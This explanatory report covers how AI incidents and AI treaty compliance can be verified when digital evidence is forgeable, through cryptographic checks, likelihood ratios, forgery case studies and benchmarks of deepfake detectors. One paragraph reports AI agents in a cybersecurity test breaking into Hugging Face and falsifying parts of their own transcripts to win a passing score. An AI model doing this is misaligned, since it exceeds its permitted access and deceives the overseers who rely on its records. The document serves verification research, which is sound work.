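# Verifying AI Incidents and Treaty Compliance When Digital Evidence Can Be Forged

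## What has to be verified and who might forge the evidence

Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party has kept a commitment or reported an event truthfully. States have done this for decades under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and they are beginning to need it for artificial intelligence. The host is the state or company whose conduct is in question. The inspector is the party that checks, which can be another state, an international body or an outside investigator. The inspector may be checking a promise, such as a limit on the AI systems the host may build, or an account of an AI incident, which is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its permitted bounds. In both cases much of the evidence is digital, and digital evidence has become easy to fabricate.

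In a hypothetical case, State A announces that on the night of 3 March an AI system belonging to State B broke into the control network of A's electricity grid. Officials in A show a forty-second screen recording of the system at work and a log of connections from a data centre in B. B's foreign ministry replies that a video generator made the recording and that somebody in A typed the log. Every file fits both accounts, so a third government that has to take a side cannot decide between them by watching the video again.

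Governments have little agreed procedure for such a dispute. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US treasury secretary said that the two countries' presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That month the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

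### Two tasks, three steps

Assessing State A's accusation means establishing what happened on one network on one night, and who or what did it. Arms control inspectors have more often checked continuing compliance, meaning whether a host has stayed within a rule over months or years. Researchers have proposed limits on the computing power used to train an AI system, and these would need that kind of continuing check.

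Monitoring continuing compliance and investigating an incident give a forger different opportunities. In compliance monitoring, the parties know beforehand what they will measure, so they can agree on instruments, seals and visits before there is anything to hide. But the inspector has to establish that something did not happen, and a dishonest host has months to prepare a false picture. An incident investigator has a definite event to look for, but has to rely on whatever was recording at the time, usually on machines that belong to one of the parties to the dispute.

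A host's refusal to hand over its logs is weak evidence of guilt, because honest hosts also have reasons to withhold information. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the AI case looks more like arms control than ordinary rule-checking, because information about the host may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. States fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead of competitors.

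Both tasks involve three steps: collecting data, establishing the facts from the data, and deciding whether those facts break a rule. Arms control specialists have not always separated these steps. In *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass (1985) tabulated the provisions of arms control treaties under two headings, monitoring techniques and compliance procedures. Monitoring techniques ranged from remote sensing to unrestricted on-site inspection, and compliance procedures ranged from a bare duty to consult to an international control organisation. The table had no separate heading for establishing the facts. This omission probably did little harm where inspectors relied on their own satellites and seismic stations, but where the host or the accuser supplies the evidence, a forgery succeeds or fails at this step.

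In the grid case, collecting data means obtaining the recording, the log and, if A permits it, the router that wrote the log. Judging the facts means determining whether the connections took place and whether an AI system in B made them. If one did, whether B complied depends on the rule. If the system acted without an order from anyone, B would not have violated a ban on ordering attacks, but it would have violated a duty to keep AI systems within their permitted bounds.

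That last decision also depends on scale. In his preface to Krass's study, Frank Blackaby, the institute's director, wrote, "Total certainty is unobtainable", and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. An inspector can tolerate some undetected forgery if all it could hide is a trivial overrun of a limit, but not even one forgery that hides a large overrun.

### Four possible forgers

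A host that has broken a rule wants to keep what it gained and escape the penalty. Harack writes that without robust evidence of compliance, a firm could secretly violate industry-wide safety rules and gain an advantage over firms that obey them. The host also has the best access to the evidence, since it runs the data centres, the sensors and the machines that keep the logs. It seldom needs to fabricate a recording from scratch, because it can delete an hour from a log or copy Monday's camera footage over Tuesday's.

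An accuser has to produce evidence, and usually wants a pretext. Before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany (Byman, Gao and colleagues, *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, 2023).

A dispute from the winter of 2025–26 is closer to the grid case, although nobody has shown that any of its files were forged. In late December, Russia's foreign minister claimed that Ukraine had tried to attack a residence of Vladimir Putin with drones, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy called the claim a fabrication (Hallam, Hubenko and Tamsut, *Russia says Ukraine attacked Putin's residence, Kyiv denies*, 2025). The Russian defence ministry then showed a map of the flight paths of more than 90 drones and footage of what it said was a downed aircraft. By the ministry's own account, more than half of the drones came down hundreds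 of kilometres from the residence, in regions that Ukraine frequently strikes. The Moscow Times (2026) pointed out that the ministry did not explain how it knew where those drones were heading. On 1 January, the ministry said it had decoded one drone's navigation data and given the data and a drone component to American officials in Moscow (MIA, *Russia says it gave US proof of foiled Ukraine hit*, 2026).

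By then the CIA had found no attempt on Putin or his residences and had concluded that Ukraine was aiming at a military installation elsewhere in the same region, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim*. Fourteen residents of a nearby town told an independent outlet that they had heard no explosions that night. If the CIA was right, drones did fly, and the map and the footage could both be genuine even though the accusation was false. The error would then be in inferring the target from the flight path, and examining the files for tampering would not reveal it.

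Motive does not show which government is telling the truth either. Moscow said it would revise its negotiating position after the alleged attack, and Zelenskyy said Russia was "looking for a pretext" for new attacks, The Kyiv Independent reported. But if Ukraine had struck at a president's residence during peace talks, it would have had an equally good reason to deny it.

A third party may forge evidence because it wants two sides to quarrel. It might be a state that benefits when two rivals stop cooperating, or an armed group that opposes a truce. It doesn't need to persuade the world directly, because it can plant the files where the accuser will find them and sincerely present them as real. Byman and colleagues write that several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar in 2017 after a computer hack spread fake quotations from Qatar's emir. The quotations alone would not show whether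 the hacker worked for one of those states or for a third party.

The fourth possible forger is the AI system whose conduct is in question. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. The agents' inputs, reasoning, messages and actions were stored in records called transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents wanted a passing score and wrongly expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts. A host can therefore hand over a false record without knowing it.

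### What a fabrication now takes

Footage is the best-documented case of forgery. Byman and colleagues describe TREAD, a Northwestern University program that makes deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. It trains two neural networks against each other. One generates images and the other classifies images as real or generated. The generator improves each time its images are detected, and training continues until neither network gets any better. To make a deepfake, a speaker records a 15- to 20-minute video, and the operator adds an audio recording and a good headshot of the target. Training takes several hours. The speaker can then record a speech of any length, and the program turns it into a video of the target giving that speech. The code came from public sources, and Byman and colleagues estimate that the hardware costs perhaps no more than $10,000.

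That figure describes the situation in January 2023 and is now best read as an upper limit. By the end of 2025, consumer services such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate video with matching speech from a written description. State A's screen recording would be even easier to forge. It shows text moving on a screen, so a forger could type the commands on a spare computer and film the result without using AI.

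Satellite images can be forged with the same methods, since generators of this type exist for every form of digital content. Generating the picture is easy, but the forger also has to match the shadows, weather and ground traffic of a particular hour, and any other satellite that passed over that day may have taken an image that contradicts the fake. A language model can likewise write a plausible order or memorandum in seconds, but people who know the office it supposedly came from can check its names, dates and file numbers. The Qatar forgery took no artistry, but it did require access to an outlet that readers trusted.

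Computer logs are mostly plain text. Anyone with permission to edit the file can change a line, and a short program can write thousands of invented lines in the right format. The hard part is keeping them consistent with each other and with the logs of every other machine that handled the same traffic. State A can falsify its own router's log, but the telephone company that carried the connections also has records.

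Sensor readings, such as those from a seismometer or an electricity meter, can be forged in two ways. A forger can change the stored numbers, or can leave the file alone and deceive the instrument, for instance by routing part of a building's power supply around the meter. The second method leaves no trace of tampering in the file. The navigation data in the Russian case raise a related problem. Whoever holds a captured drone also controls its memory, so the Americans had to consider whether anyone had altered the data after the drone fell and before they received it.

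In all of these cases, a forger can make the file easily but will find it harder to get access to the right machine and make the file match records that other people hold.

Someone who can forge one file may be unable to forge everything that would have to agree with it. A sceptic who thinks AI agreements are unenforceable has to assume otherwise. The sceptic argues that breaches leave mostly digital traces, which every party with a motive can easily forge, so no trace can settle a dispute and a state that signs such an agreement gets nothing it could ever enforce. That argument looks right for the grid case as described, where the only evidence is two loose files and a denial.

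### Hash, digital signature and time stamp

Three cryptographic tools make it harder to alter a file after the event. For a toy example that can be worked by hand, suppose the router on A's grid network counted the connections in three successive minutes and logged 12, 40 and 7.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A toy hash for the log 12, 40, 7 adds the first number, twice the second and three times the third, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder. The sum is 12 + 80 + 21 = 113, so the hash is 16. If somebody later changes the 40 to a 4, the hash becomes 41, and anyone who wrote down 16 will notice. This toy hash is weak, because a forger who also changes the 7 to 31 brings the sum back to 113 and the hash back to 16. Designers of real hash functions try to prevent this. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into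 a code of 256 binary digits. It is meant to leave a forger who wants a different file with the same code no better method than trial and error, which would take around 2 to the power of 256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

A hash alone does not help if the forger can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it for a given file, while others can check it. Suppose the router's secret key is the number 59. The router raises the hash, 16, to the power of 59 and divides by 115, and the remainder, 101, is the signature. Checking it takes only public information. The checker cubes 101 to get 1,030,301 and divides by 115, which leaves a remainder of 16, matching the hash of the log. The altered log has the hash 41, so the signature no longer fits, and making a new one requires the secret key. With numbers this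 small, anyone could factor 115 into 5 and 23 and work out the key from those factors. In real systems of this type, the public number has hundreds of digits, and security depends on the difficulty of factoring it.

The signature establishes only that the holder of the key signed 12, 40, 7. In the grid case, that holder is A's own grid operator, which could sign an invented log as easily as a true one.

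To time-stamp the log, the operator sends its hash to an outside service on the night of 3 March. The service adds the date and time and signs them together with the hash, using its own key. The log must then have existed by that night. State A could still have fabricated it on 2 March as part of a plan, but not on 10 March in response to B's denial. This holds only if the service is honest, so the two states would want to use one that neither controls, or use several services.

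The service receives the hash and never sees the log. Because the log contains only three small numbers, the service could guess them by trying every combination, so in practice the sender adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. A hash used this way is a simple form of what cryptographers call a commitment, a code that identifies data without revealing them. Harack proposes using commitments to check continuing compliance. A host's hardware would produce them while running its private computations. A secure data centre overseen jointly by both sides would later use them to check whether the data the host supplies are the data it originally used.

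## Authentic, true and complete: what evidence must be

Even if nobody forged State A's recording and log, that would not prove that State B attacked A's electricity grid. An inspector also has to know whether the claim attached to the files is true, whether anything important is missing, and who was responsible for what the files show. Each of these needs a separate check, because evidence that passes one test can fail another.

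### Three properties and a fourth question

An item of evidence is authentic if its stated source made it at the stated time and place, and nobody has altered it since. Authenticity therefore depends on what somebody says the item is. If A took an old recording of a security exercise and dated it 3 March, the recording would not be an authentic record of that night, even if nobody had altered the footage.

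A claim is true if things happened as it describes. Suppose A's grid operator did make the recording on 3 March, and it shows the operator's own AI security tool searching for weak passwords. Officials in A publish it under the caption "State B's system attacks our grid". Examining the file would show only that the recording is authentic, because the false claim is in the caption. The Russian defence ministry's drone footage may have been misleading in the same way, if the CIA was right about the target.

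A forged document can also describe a real event. Suppose B's defence ministry did order the attack, by telephone. An informant who overheard the call has no proof of it, so he forges a written order on ministry letterhead. If A relies on the written order and B proves it was forged, B will look innocent even though it is guilty.

Evidence is complete if it includes everything the source recorded that bears on the claim. Suppose the router that counted 12, 40 and 7 connections in three successive minutes signs each minute's count separately. An operator could hand over the 12 and the 7 but withhold the 40, and every record supplied would still be genuine and have a valid signature. If the router numbers its entries, the inspector will notice the gap, but numbering does not help if the missing entries are on a second router that nobody has mentioned.

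Completeness matters most when monitoring continuing compliance, because the inspector has to establish that something did not happen. In December 2002, Iraq gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, what a UN resolution called a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the declaration matched what the agency already understood about Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, but added nothing significant on the questions open since 1998. The agency could check the declared facts against its own records, but it had to inspect sites to find out whether Iraq had left something out. Between late November and mid-March, its teams carried out 237 inspections at some 148 locations, 27 of them new.

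Hashes, signatures and time stamps mainly protect authenticity, and only from the moment somebody applies them. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence at the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) points out that a credential recording a file's origin and edits also cannot prove that the event happened as shown, or that the item is complete in its context.

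Even authentic, true and complete evidence may not settle attribution, the question of who carried out the acts it shows. If A's log is accurate, it establishes that connections came from a data centre in B. The data centre's owner, a customer renting machines there or an intruder working from a third country may have made them. Defendants have long relied on this uncertainty. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) mentions the "Some Other Dude Did It Defence" and the related Trojan horse defence, in which the accused says that malicious software on his own computer was responsible. A good log may identify only the machine, so an investigator answering such a defence has to trace the activity from the machine to an account, from the account to a person or an AI system, and from there to whoever gave the order, if anyone did.

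### The letters on uranium from Niger

In the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments argued that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear weapons programme and had sought uranium in Africa. The US government had letters, apparently between Iraqi agents and officials in Niger, about a uranium sale. It gave them to the IAEA in February 2003 and warned that it had questions about some of the claims, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

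In a statement to the UN Security Council on 7 March, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, described how the agency had investigated the letters. It asked both governments about the alleged sale, and both denied it. Iraq added that one of its officials had toured several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, and suggested that this trip might have started the reports. The agency then obtained correspondence from various bodies of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the letters. ElBaradei said that the letters were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed.

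The forger had made mistakes that anyone with a reference book could have caught. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that names and titles in the letters did not match the people who held office at the time. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter was dated October 2000 but had the signature of a man who had stopped being foreign minister many years earlier, and that it was on paper from a military government of the 1980s. The same sources called the president's signature on another letter "childlike". One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

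American agencies had held copies of the letters since October 2002. The US Senate's intelligence committee, in the *Niger Conclusions* of its report on prewar intelligence, found that analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not examined them carefully enough to see the "obvious problems", even after a State Department analyst alerted them. A crude forgery went undetected for months because the agencies holding it did not do a simple check. Four days after ElBaradei's statement, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute his conclusion.

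ElBaradei called the specific allegations "unfounded", meaning that nothing now supported them, which is weaker than calling them false. The IAEA repeated in April that the forgery did not automatically show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. People still disagreed about whether it had tried, even after they agreed that the letters were forged. *The search for WMD*, a section of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, records that an official British review in July 2004 found the intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium ore from Niger in 1999 credible. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found a single offer of uranium to Baghdad, which Iraq had turned down because of sanctions.

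Exposing the letters as forgeries did not identify the forger either. The Senate committee left that question to the FBI, which was investigating whether the letters were part of a disinformation campaign.

### What a language model would change

A forger today could avoid most of those mistakes. A language model with web access could find in minutes who was Niger's foreign minister in October 2000 and what day of the week 7 July was. It could also draft the letters in correct official French. The letterhead and signatures would take more effort, but an image generator can imitate both if the forger has genuine examples to copy.

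The model would still have to guess unpublished facts, such as the ministry's letter numbers or who was travelling on a given day. Comparing the letter with real government correspondence, as the IAEA did, could therefore still reveal a forgery even if all its public facts were correct.

But that comparison relied on papers from Niger, one of the two governments under suspicion. Niger had a reason to deny a forbidden sale and, if guilty, could have supplied doctored samples to make a genuine letter look forged. The errors of date and office were better evidence of forgery because outsiders could confirm them without relying on Niger. A language model removes such errors, so a well-made forgery in a dispute over an AI system would similarly leave the inspector more dependent on the host's own records.

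### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's argument that AI agreements are unenforceable rests on three premises:

1. Inspectors can check AI agreements only through digital evidence.
2. Forgers can fabricate any digital evidence without detection.
3. Evidence that somebody could have forged proves nothing.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

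Premise 1 is about the means available to inspectors. It has some support, since an inspector could not learn much by examining an AI company's public products from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such checks would miss systems that the host does not offer to the public, and that a dishonest host might recognise the test and fake its results. But it also analyses more than 20 other mechanisms, and one of its proposals is to use analog sensors attached to AI chips to account for computing. Premise 2 is about what forgers can do, which may differ for a video, a chip's signed statement and an instrument reading. Both premises have to be tested against particular methods and cases. Premise 3 is about reasoning, so arithmetic can test it here.

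If "proves" means "establishes beyond any possible doubt", premise 3 is true but also rules out paper contracts and witnesses, since people forged contracts and lied under oath long before computers. Photographs have never met that standard either. Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that the history of photographic manipulation contains important precedents for today's fakes. Premise 3 is a special problem for AI agreements only if it means that forgeable evidence gives a reasonable person no grounds at all for changing her mind.

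### How much a forgeable video is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, because it was equally likely either way.

Suppose that before seeing State A's video, a third government thinks there is a 10% chance that the accusation is true. Out of 1,000 such accusations, 100 would be true and 900 false. Suppose also that the accuser has a video in 90% of the true cases. If forgery is very hard, an accuser might have such a video in only 1% of the false cases, perhaps because somebody honestly misread a recording. The video is then 90 times as likely if the accusation is true. There would be 90 true accusations with a video and 9 false ones, so an accusation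 with a video would have a 90 in 99 chance of being true, or 91%.

If forgery becomes so easy that accusers produce a convincing video in 30% of the false cases, the ratio falls to 3. There are still 90 true accusations with a video, but now there are 270 false ones, so the chance that an accusation with a video is true is 90 out of 360, or 25%.

The general rule uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives 10 to 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 1 to 3, which are the same 91% and 25% as before. All the inputs are invented, but the table shows roughly how the result changes between the extremes.

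| False accusations that come with a video | Likelihood ratio | Chance the accusation is true, given the video |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 3.9% | 23 | 72% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

Premise 3 holds only in the last row, where a false accuser is as likely to produce a video as a truthful one. A case does not belong in that row just because forgery is possible. Even at a ratio of 3, the video raises the chance from 10% to 25%, which could well justify sending an inspector, though not announcing a finding of guilt.

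Which row applies depends on what forgery costs, who has the opportunity and who has a motive. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) likewise describes the risk as shaped by actors, incentives and distribution channels as well as image quality. In the third row, honest mistakes account for 1 of the 30 percentage points and forgers for the other 29. Suppose the video must also match the telephone company's connection records, and only one forger in ten can arrange that. Forgery then contributes 2.9 points, the total falls to 3.9%, and the chance of truth recovers to 72%. This improvement comes from making access harder, with no change in the software for making fakes, and an inspector can often influence access.

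Philosophers have argued over how much fakes weaken recordings as evidence. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may increase the probability of false positives but argues that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. The argument draws on biologists' models of animal signals. For example, harmless hoverflies look like wasps, but birds still benefit from avoiding black and yellow stripes as long as enough striped insects sting. This is reassuring about recordings on average, but less so when one hostile state accuses another, because the people most likely to supply a recording also have the most to gain from faking one.

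The likelihood ratio also explains why ElBaradei was right to say only "unfounded". An Italian journalist had obtained the Niger letters from a source who wanted 15,000 euros for them. Someone forging letters for money would have much the same reason to do it whether or not Iraq wanted uranium, so once the forgery was known, the letters' likelihood ratio was close to 1. A reasonable person would then return to her earlier estimate of the probability that Iraq wanted uranium, rather than lower it to zero.

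Nobody knows the real numbers. No one has a list of 1,000 comparable accusations, and governments will estimate the risk of forgery to suit themselves. Suppose A's ally and B's ally both start at 10%, but A's ally puts the video's likelihood ratio at 30 and B's ally puts it at 1.5. After seeing the same video, A's ally is at 77% and B's ally is at 14%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) holds that strong verification is crucial whether states "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify". When states distrust each other, evidence is useful only if its ratio stays high on the other side's assumptions too.

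The incentive to forge would also grow if governments began imposing sanctions based on a single video. More accusers would then fake one, and the ratio would move towards 1. So a weaker version of premise 3 still holds, namely that evidence proves little if an interested party could easily forge it using only machines it controls. State A's two files fit that description, at least until somebody finds a record that A could not have produced.

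The ratio could also recover without any new record if examiners could spot nine in ten forged videos from the file itself, without rejecting genuine ones. Forgery would again add only 2.9 points to the false cases, and the video would be worth 72% instead of 25%. But part of premise 2 is that examiners cannot do this.

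## Detecting a forgery from the file itself

The sceptic's second premise was that forgers can fabricate any digital evidence undetected. An examiner who has only the file can check it for traces left by a camera or generator, inconsistencies in the scene or sound, and a watermark embedded by the generator's maker. These checks are quick and need no cooperation from the host. But in tests published in 2026, detectors missed many forgeries made with recent generators, and almost all of those that had also been degraded in the way online sharing degrades files.

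### Traces, inconsistencies and watermarks

Each cell in a camera's sensor responds to light slightly differently, so every photograph has a faint pattern of noise. If one part of a picture lacks the noise found in the rest, somebody may have pasted that part in. Image generators have no sensor, but many build a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, which can leave faint regular patterns. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites an experiment in which a detector trained on one generator also recognised the output of related generators, because they all enlarged images in a similar way.

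Inconsistencies are mistakes in what the file depicts. Shadows cast by the sun should agree with a single light source, and a voice in a large hall should echo. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the match between mouth movements and speech as a main check on video. Some clues soon go out of date because they depend on the current limits of a generator. In 2025 PolitiFact passed on a tip from Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, that many AI videos consisted of clips of eight seconds or less, because Google's Veo 3 could not generate longer ones.

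A watermark is a pattern that the generator's maker adds on purpose, and it can be invisible to people but readable by a matching program. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its SynthID watermark on over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool made at least part of that copy. Failing to find one is little evidence that the file is genuine, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark. A guilty host could also run a genuine, incriminating photograph through an AI editor, ask for a trivial change, and circulate the watermarked copy as proof that the picture is fake.

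### How a trained detector works

Most automatic detectors are neural networks. Developers train each one to separate files labelled as genuine from files labelled as generated. The detector then gives each new file a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as forged. A lower threshold catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine files. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

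The network learns whatever distinguishes the two groups in its training files. If the forgeries all came from a few generators, it may learn the marks of those generators and nothing general about genuine photographs. It then classifies anything without those marks as genuine, including the output of newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, but 60.2% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

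A network can also learn an accidental difference between real and fake training files, such as how they were compressed. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that labelled any file as fake, even a real photograph, if it had gone through the researchers' re-encoding program.

Compression causes a second problem because it discards fine detail, where many traces are. Re-recording has a similar effect. A forger can play synthetic speech through a loudspeaker and record it with an ordinary microphone. *ReplayFactor* (2026) found that this weakened the high frequencies, particularly above 4 kilohertz. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested 109 combinations of speakers and microphones. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of forgeries missed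 equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. The image detector in *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) caught about 77% of fakes in their original form, but only 45% after re-digitisation, which includes printing and scanning.

### Tests on photographs and video

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best of three open-source video detectors had an AUC of 0.96 on its original test data but 0.63 on the new collection. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio, although the audio labels relied partly on commercial detectors. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but those analysts also searched for original sources rather than relying on the file alone.

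Newer generators have made forgeries harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors, all trained on older face-manipulation videos, on 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. One detector's AUC fell from 0.94 on an older collection to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the best of the nine reached only 0.70. When the researchers retrained one of the better detectors on a single new generator, its AUC rose above 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. It did not improve on a fourth, and retraining on either of two other generators helped much less or not at all. Examiners can therefore improve detection if they obtain suitable samples, but a state that builds its own generator does not have to release any.

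False accusers might well start from a real picture and invent what happened next. To test whether detectors can catch such fakes, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine video generators the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. On a subset of 150 events, they set seven conventional detectors to flag 5% of genuine clips. The detectors caught 5.7% of the fakes on average, barely more than the 5% that guessing would catch. Specialised AI models caught 46% of the same fakes. That fell to 1.4% after the researchers imitated social media sharing by compressing the clips, halving the resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge.

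Detectors did better on still images, though not well. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. The most accurate was a general-purpose model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Besides traces, general-purpose models also use captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of the news. At least three quarters of the detectors answered "real" on 37% of the fakes, which limits the benefit of consulting several detectors.

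One image in that test closely resembles a forged proof of treaty compliance. Someone had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it to show that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors classified both the original and the edited version correctly.

### Human judges

People do little better. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 student volunteers, who recognised 52.6% of the new fakes and 76% of the genuine clips. The 20 reviewers in the crisis study identified 60.3% of the fakes but mistook 22.8% of the genuine clips for fakes, and 633 fakes each fooled all five people who reviewed them. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 participants recognised 43% of videos generated from text alone, which is worse than guessing.

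People and detectors do not always miss the same files, however, so an examiner should use both. The volunteers recognised as fake only 25% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a real opening frame, but Shykula and colleagues note that these clips were among the easier ones for detectors.

### Fabricated satellite images

Treaty monitoring has relied on satellite photographs for half a century. In 1972 CIA director Richard Helms called reconnaissance satellites "the primary means of verification for SALT", the US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, according to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. A government that uses its own satellites knows where its pictures come from. But companies now sell detailed images, and *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) describes how outside analysts can use fleets of satellites that revisit a site as often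 as every 20 minutes. Those analysts, and the governments they hope to convince, depend on files that others have handled.

During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, forgers often altered genuine pictures. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes a pair of images in the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. The first was a genuine Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain. In the second, buildings had changed shape, and AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that it contained a SynthID watermark. But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, so exposing the forgery did not show whether the attack had happened.

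Such images became even easier to make on 30 July 2026, when Google Earth introduced a tool that added whatever a user described to a satellite view. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear analyst Matt Korda showed a fake Russian missile silo he had made with the tool, next to a real one. Google pointed out that every image had a SynthID watermark, but Korda argued that casual viewers would not check for one. Google withdrew the tool the next day, saying it would strengthen the safeguards.

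Detectors designed for faces use clues such as blinking and skin texture, which a picture of a missile base doesn't contain. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on aerial and satellite images. One of them, AIDE, correctly classified 99% of images from familiar sources. When the fakes came from new generators, it caught 79% of them and accepted 98% of the genuine images. When the genuine images also came from unfamiliar collections, another detector, Co-Spy, accepted only 54% of them. Arndt and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in sensors and image processing. An inspector relying on Co-Spy could accuse an honest state of forgery because the state had started using a new satellite.

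### Text documents and computer logs

A photograph contains millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and a forger has to get their pattern right. The router log in the grid case contains three numbers, 12, 40 and 7. If someone changes the 40 to a 4, it looks like any other 4, and there is no noise or texture to examine. The file's modification date might reveal the change, but a forger can reset it. A long forged log can contain other mistakes, such as events in an impossible order, but a careful forger avoids most of them by copying a genuine log and changing a few lines.

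Some programs estimate whether a language model wrote a document, but even a correct answer would not show whether the document is authentic. Officials can use a language model to draft a genuine order, and a forger can type a false one by hand. A model's maker could watermark long passages of prose by making the model slightly favour certain words, but this would not work for a log entry, because the format determines almost every character.

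State A's screen recording has a similar weakness. If somebody in A staged it with a spare computer and a camera, the video would be a forgery with real camera noise, and even a perfect AI detector would classify it as not AI-generated.

### From a flag to a public finding

Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. An inspector runs it on 1,000 files, of which 20 are forged. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the 980 genuine files. If the inspector publicly called all 67 flagged files forgeries, about 73% of those claims would be wrong.

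The detector is still useful because a flag multiplies the odds of forgery by 18 (a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 5), but those odds started at only 1 to 49. If other evidence had already given a file an even chance of being forged, the same flag would raise that chance to 95%.

The table applies the calculation to measured error rates, again assuming 20 forgeries among 1,000 files. The tests used different material, so the rows can't be used to rank the judges.

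| Judge and material | Forgeries caught | Genuine files flagged | Share of flagged files that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 44% |
| B-Free, same images | 36% | 3.1% | 19% |
| Human reviewers, crisis videos (Liang and colleagues) | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Co-Spy, satellite images from new sources (Arndt and colleagues) | 83% | 46% | 4% |

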